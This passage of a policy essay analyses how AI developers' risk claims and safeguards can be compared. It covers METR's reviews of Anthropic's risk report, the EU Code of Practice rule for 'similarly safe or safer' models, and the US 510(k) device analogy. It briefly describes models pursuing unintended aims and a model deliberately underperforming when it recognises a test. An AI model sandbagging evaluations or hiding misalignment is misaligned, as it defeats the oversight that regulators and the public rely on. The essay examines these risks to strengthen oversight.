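The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list, the program calculates the probabilities correctly, and the definition of harm covers what people care about. A realistic list would be enormous, so the true theory might start with a probability of one in a billion. The cut-off would then be one in 20 billion, and some alarming theory would nearly always have a probability above that, so the program would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that excessive caution and the difficulty of the calculation are open problems.

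### Comparing two safeguards for one model

If nobody can establish the total risk, a developer may still be able to tell which of two safeguards reduces it more. Suppose attackers make N attempts a year to misuse a model, a safeguard lets through a share s of them, and each attempt that gets through has a chance h of causing serious harm. The expected number of serious harms per year is

N × s × h.

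Nobody knows N or h, but if they are the same for both safeguards, they cancel, and the ratio of the two risks is s₁/s₂. With 10,000 attempts a year and h at one in a million, safeguards that let through 2% and 6% of attempts give 0.0002 and 0.0006 serious harms per year. If h is really one in 1,000, both figures are 1,000 times higher, at 0.2 and 0.6, but the ranking is the same.

The developer does need good estimates of s, and upper limits alone won't do, as the 3/n example shows. If testers make the same 1,000 attempts against both safeguards, and 20 get past one and 60 past the other, the 95% intervals are about 1.2–3.1% and 4.6–7.7%. The first safeguard is better against attempts like these. (The EU's Code of Practice gives legal weight to a related comparison, between a new model and one already accepted as safe.)

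The cancellation fails when a shared assumption matters more to one safeguard than to the other. Suppose the 2% safeguard is a filter that recognizes known methods of attack, and the 6% safeguard limits access to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Both safety cases assume that the model can't invent a new method of attack. If it can, the filter misses every attempt that uses a new method, while the customer checks still stop most attackers. The table assumes that all attempts then get past the filter and 10% get past the checks.

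| Chance that the assumption is false | Expected share past the filter | Expected share past the customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 6.4% |

The order reverses when the chance that the assumption is false reaches about 4.3%. A developer who is 99% sure the assumption is true should choose the filter, while one who is 95% sure should choose the customer checks. To compare the two methods, the developer therefore needs the kind of confidence estimate that Barrett and colleagues found hard to produce.

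Proved limits on risk have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier uses the same world model to prove that the risk is at most one in a million for one insulin controller and at most two in a million for another. If the model doesn't describe one patient in 1,000, that proportion is far larger than the difference between the two limits, so which controller is safer depends mainly on how each treats those patients.

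### An outside review of a "low" risk

Anthropic's risk report makes an absolute claim, that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and it states its main conclusions in words. For example, it concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Anthropic says each line suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

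In October 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

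Someone can therefore accept a safety claim while rejecting much of the argument for it. Their reason for accepting it also affects how long the claim will hold. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the next model may not get the same low rating, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious problem for comparing ratings, because two models with the same "low" rating could differ greatly in risk. Suppose a method rates 95% of safe models as low-risk, but also 80% of dangerous ones. A low rating should then reduce someone's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.6%.

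Ratings can also change when the risk doesn't. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also says that the company revised its earlier assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed. In the weapons case, the safeguard had all along been weaker than the company thought, so comparing the old and new ratings would show when Anthropic found the gap rather than when the danger arose.

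The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic provided extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

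In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also make comparisons easier. An outsider can't tell which of two models is safer if each developer reports only a "low" risk, but could at least compare their safeguards if the developers published how many attempts their testers made against each one and how many succeeded.

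## The EU rule for models that are similarly safe or safer

A developer that can't prove a model is safe may still have good evidence that it is no more dangerous than a model already on the market. In the European Union, such evidence can replace some of the checks on the new model, under a rule in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter deals with "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Developers who follow it must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model.

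The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026.

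### The reference model and the three tests

The comparison starts with a *safe reference model*. Developers judge each risk separately, so a model could be a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. A reference has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, its developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) has received a report on it.
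2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The chapter assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights. Rivals rarely share that much, so the reference model will usually be one of the developer's own.

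A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it passes three tests:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". These benchmarks can be quick to run but must be at least state of the art. The developer may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
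3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer also has to allow for measurement errors and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the chapter doesn't say how wide.

Suppose the reference model solves 300 of 500 hacking tasks and the new model solves 310. If the tasks are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model being 4 percentage points worse to 8 points better. One developer might call the 2-point lead negligible and pass the new model. Another might want 95% confidence that the new model is no better at hacking, and would then pass it only if it solved about 274 tasks or fewer. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow the gap between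 these two standards. The chapter's wording could support either standard.

### What the status removes

The chapter attaches four main exemptions to the status.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
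| An updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
| A published summary of the report | Required where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |

A developer whose models all have the status doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety framework either.

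The developer still has to evaluate the new model itself, put safeguards in place, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a report that justifies its choice of reference and explains how the new model passes the tests, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but can come up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

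Losing the outside evaluation is probably the most serious of these changes. Suppose ten related models share a hidden flaw, and each outside evaluation has a 30% chance of finding it. If the chances are independent, evaluating all ten models finds the flaw 97% of the time, while evaluating only the reference model finds it 30% of the time. The actual benefit of ten evaluations would be smaller, because evaluators tend to use similar methods and miss the same things. Still, an evaluation that seems redundant can find something an earlier one missed.

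During the drafting, the think tank interface argued that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final chapter includes a similar exemption, giving 20 business days as an example of the search period, but it also exempts similarly safe models. The think tank also argued that a firm requirement would encourage new evaluators to enter the market and bring down costs. Exempting a large share of models would weaken that effect. The AI Office has also been working on the supply of evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

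### The case for the rule

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management organization SaferAI, explains the rule with three of Anthropic's models. He imagines a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, with Opus the most capable. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can put most of its effort into Opus. Campos somewhat overstates the exemptions when he says that very few specific duties would remain for the smaller models. But the rule does save work, because the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of most systemic risks, and developers have at least four risks to evaluate.

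The number of models is another reason to avoid repeated work. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. If qualified evaluators are scarce, evaluating a slightly altered old model may take them away from a new and more dangerous one.

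The comparison is most convincing when the reference model stays on sale under the same conditions. An attacker who can already use Opus gains little from a weaker model, just as someone who has a precise count learns nothing from a noisier version of it. But the weaker model may be cheaper and faster, so a fraudster who wants to send a million personalized messages might choose Haiku even if Opus writes better ones. The chapter lists scalability as a possible source of risk, so a careful developer would consider it under the third test. The benchmark test could easily miss it, because most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, not what it costs to do it a million times.

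### What the new model inherits

If R is the reference's true risk and the new model adds at most d, then

risk of the new model ≤ R + d.

The three tests are about d. If d is tiny and R is one in a million per year, the new model is very safe, but if R is one in 100, a model that is about 10,000 times as dangerous can pass the same tests. Showing that the new model is no worse than the reference therefore leaves the developer as uncertain about the new model's risk as it was about the reference's.

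If the reference model has completed the full assessment, the developer has at least had to argue that R is acceptable. A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without that argument. The developer only has to know the model well, which the chapter assumes for the developer's own models, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that never looked for biological dangers in an old model may well have no such grounds.

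In practice, the old models had been tested to some extent. In their statement, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, and all three companies had their own safety policies. Newer models are now much more capable, so these older ones are useful mainly as references for small, cheap models. The exception for old models will therefore matter less each year, but it can still let a new model skip outside evaluation based on a comparison with a reference model that never had to meet the chapter's standard.

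Like a comparison of bounds, the benchmark test can mislead when it underestimates one model more than the other. Suppose the reference model scores 60% and would reach 62% with the best prompts and tools, while the new model scores 58% and would reach 70%. The new model passes the benchmark test even though it is more capable. It is fair to assume that the tests miss about as much of both models' ability when the new model is a lightly modified copy of the reference, but not when its developer trained it in a new way.

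If a model deliberately underperforms when it recognizes a test, the comparison rule could remove the outside evaluation most likely to detect this. The chapter requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full ability and to minimize such deception, but the developers themselves judge whether they have succeeded.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to follow the chapter, lists possible benchmarks for each risk. It also warns that benchmark scores don't clearly map to the ability to do real-world harm. As in the earlier comparison of two safeguards, an unknown that both models share doesn't affect the comparison, but the models may differ in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure.

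### Whether small increases can add up

Suppose model B passes by comparison with A, model C by comparison with B, and so on. If each model is 2% riskier than the one before, every step might look immaterial, but after 20 steps the risk is 49% higher than A's. This can happen only if a model that used the exemptions can itself become a reference.

The chapter doesn't address this directly. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Outside evaluation is part of that process, so a model that skipped it doesn't seem to qualify. But the chapter requires outside evaluation only of models that lack the status, so a developer could argue that its exempt model completed the process by meeting every requirement that applied to it.

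The stricter reading is better supported. When a reference loses its status, the chapter requires developers to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for any model that relied on it, unless they can find another reference. An exempt model that skipped those parts has not completed the full process. Readers are also meant to interpret the chapter's provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of unexamined increases would defeat that purpose. But METR's template, which requires a reference to have completed a process "adherent to" the chapter, is compatible with both readings, so a short clarification from the AI Office would help.

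On the strict reading, every exempt model must be compared directly with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025. B, C and D could each be 2% riskier than A, but none could be 49% riskier. The total risk could still grow. If ten models are each as risky as A and each attracts as many new users as A has, their combined risk may be close to ten times A's. The chapter lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, but each comparison is between one new model and one reference model.

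### Six months after a reference fails

If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to deal with any model that relied on it. The developer can find another reference that the model matches, or treat the model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the skipped checks.

This makes sense if the reason has little to do with the new model. For example, researchers might find a way around the reference's safeguards that doesn't work on the new model's. If the new model has the same problem, six months would be a long time to wait, but other duties then apply. The developer has to update its report within a reasonable time if something seriously undermines its case for the new model. The chapter gives a serious incident with a similar model as an example. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer has to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, as necessary.

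Finding another reference is less reassuring. Models from the same family often share weaknesses, so a developer might replace a reference that has a known flaw with one that has the same flaw, not yet discovered. The ban on references that give reasonable grounds for concern should prevent this if the developer checks the replacement for the flaw.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

The United States has used a similar rule for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.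 Devices sold before the 1976 law took effect could serve as predicates although the FDA had never reviewed them, much like AI models from before July 2025.

Unlike the stricter reading of the EU rule, the American procedure lets a manufacturer compare a new device with one that was itself cleared by comparison. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, to 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The manufacturer, DePuy, didn't have to test the hip in a clinical trial before selling it. It recalled the hip in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

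The faulty hip implant shows that a long series of comparisons can end with a product that nobody has tested properly. A single case can't establish how often the procedure fails, and many cleared devices differ from their predicates only in minor ways. The US Supreme Court had written in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety".

The EU rule is stricter than the American one in some ways. It probably forbids chains, and it sets a deadline for models whose reference fails, whereas an American device generally keeps its clearance if its predicate later leaves the market. But the EU rule is laxer in letting the developer decide whether its model is similarly safe or safer, a decision the AI Office can check afterwards. The FDA decides whether a device is equivalent before the manufacturer can sell it.

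### Comparisons with competitors' models

The chapter also includes a comparison with other companies' models. A developer doesn't have to follow the chapter's security rules, which protect a model from theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. This is a good argument if the public model is better at everything that matters. It works even if the public model is dangerous, because only the danger added by the theft is relevant. But as developers publish the weights of stronger models, more closed models become exempt, whether or not publishing those weights was a good idea.

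Companies have applied similar reasoning to their safeguards against misuse. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a similar adjustment, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding only slightly to the risk.

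This reasoning is flawed because every company can use it at once. Suppose five companies sell powerful models without safeguards, and 100 attackers a year will use any such model. If one company restores its safeguards, the attackers switch to the other four, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk. But if all five restored their safeguards, most of the attacks might stop. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor slows a decline in safeguards but doesn't rule it out, because the competitor could lower its standards again.

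METR's template uses comparisons with competitors' models to tighten safeguards, whereas the EU rule uses them to relax safeguards. The template's example of a risk tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had added safeguards because the models might have reached a similar threshold. A new model that performs about as well on biological benchmarks is presumed to have reached the tier too, unless better evidence shows otherwise, and its developer has to add safeguards. A mistaken comparison will probably lead to unnecessary precautions under the template, but under the EU rule it can remove a precaution that was needed. It would therefore be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before using a comparison to relax safeguards than to tighten them.

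### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act. There seems to be no public record yet of a developer claiming that a model is similarly safe or safer, or of the AI Office accepting or rejecting such a claim. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

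Developers may be using the rule even though there are no public cases. They justify the status in a report to the AI Office, and the status removes their duty to publish a summary of that report. A developer can therefore use the rule without anyone outside the AI Office knowing which reference model it chose.

Even the AI Office may find such claims hard to check. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. This matters less when a developer runs the same tests on two of its own models, but makes it hard to tell whether two developers apply the same standard when they call a difference negligible.

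Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers should have to disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For the comparison rule, the most useful disclosures would be the reference model, the benchmarks with both models' scores, and the size of the safety margin. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had approved the model that solved 310 hacking tasks or had insisted on 274.
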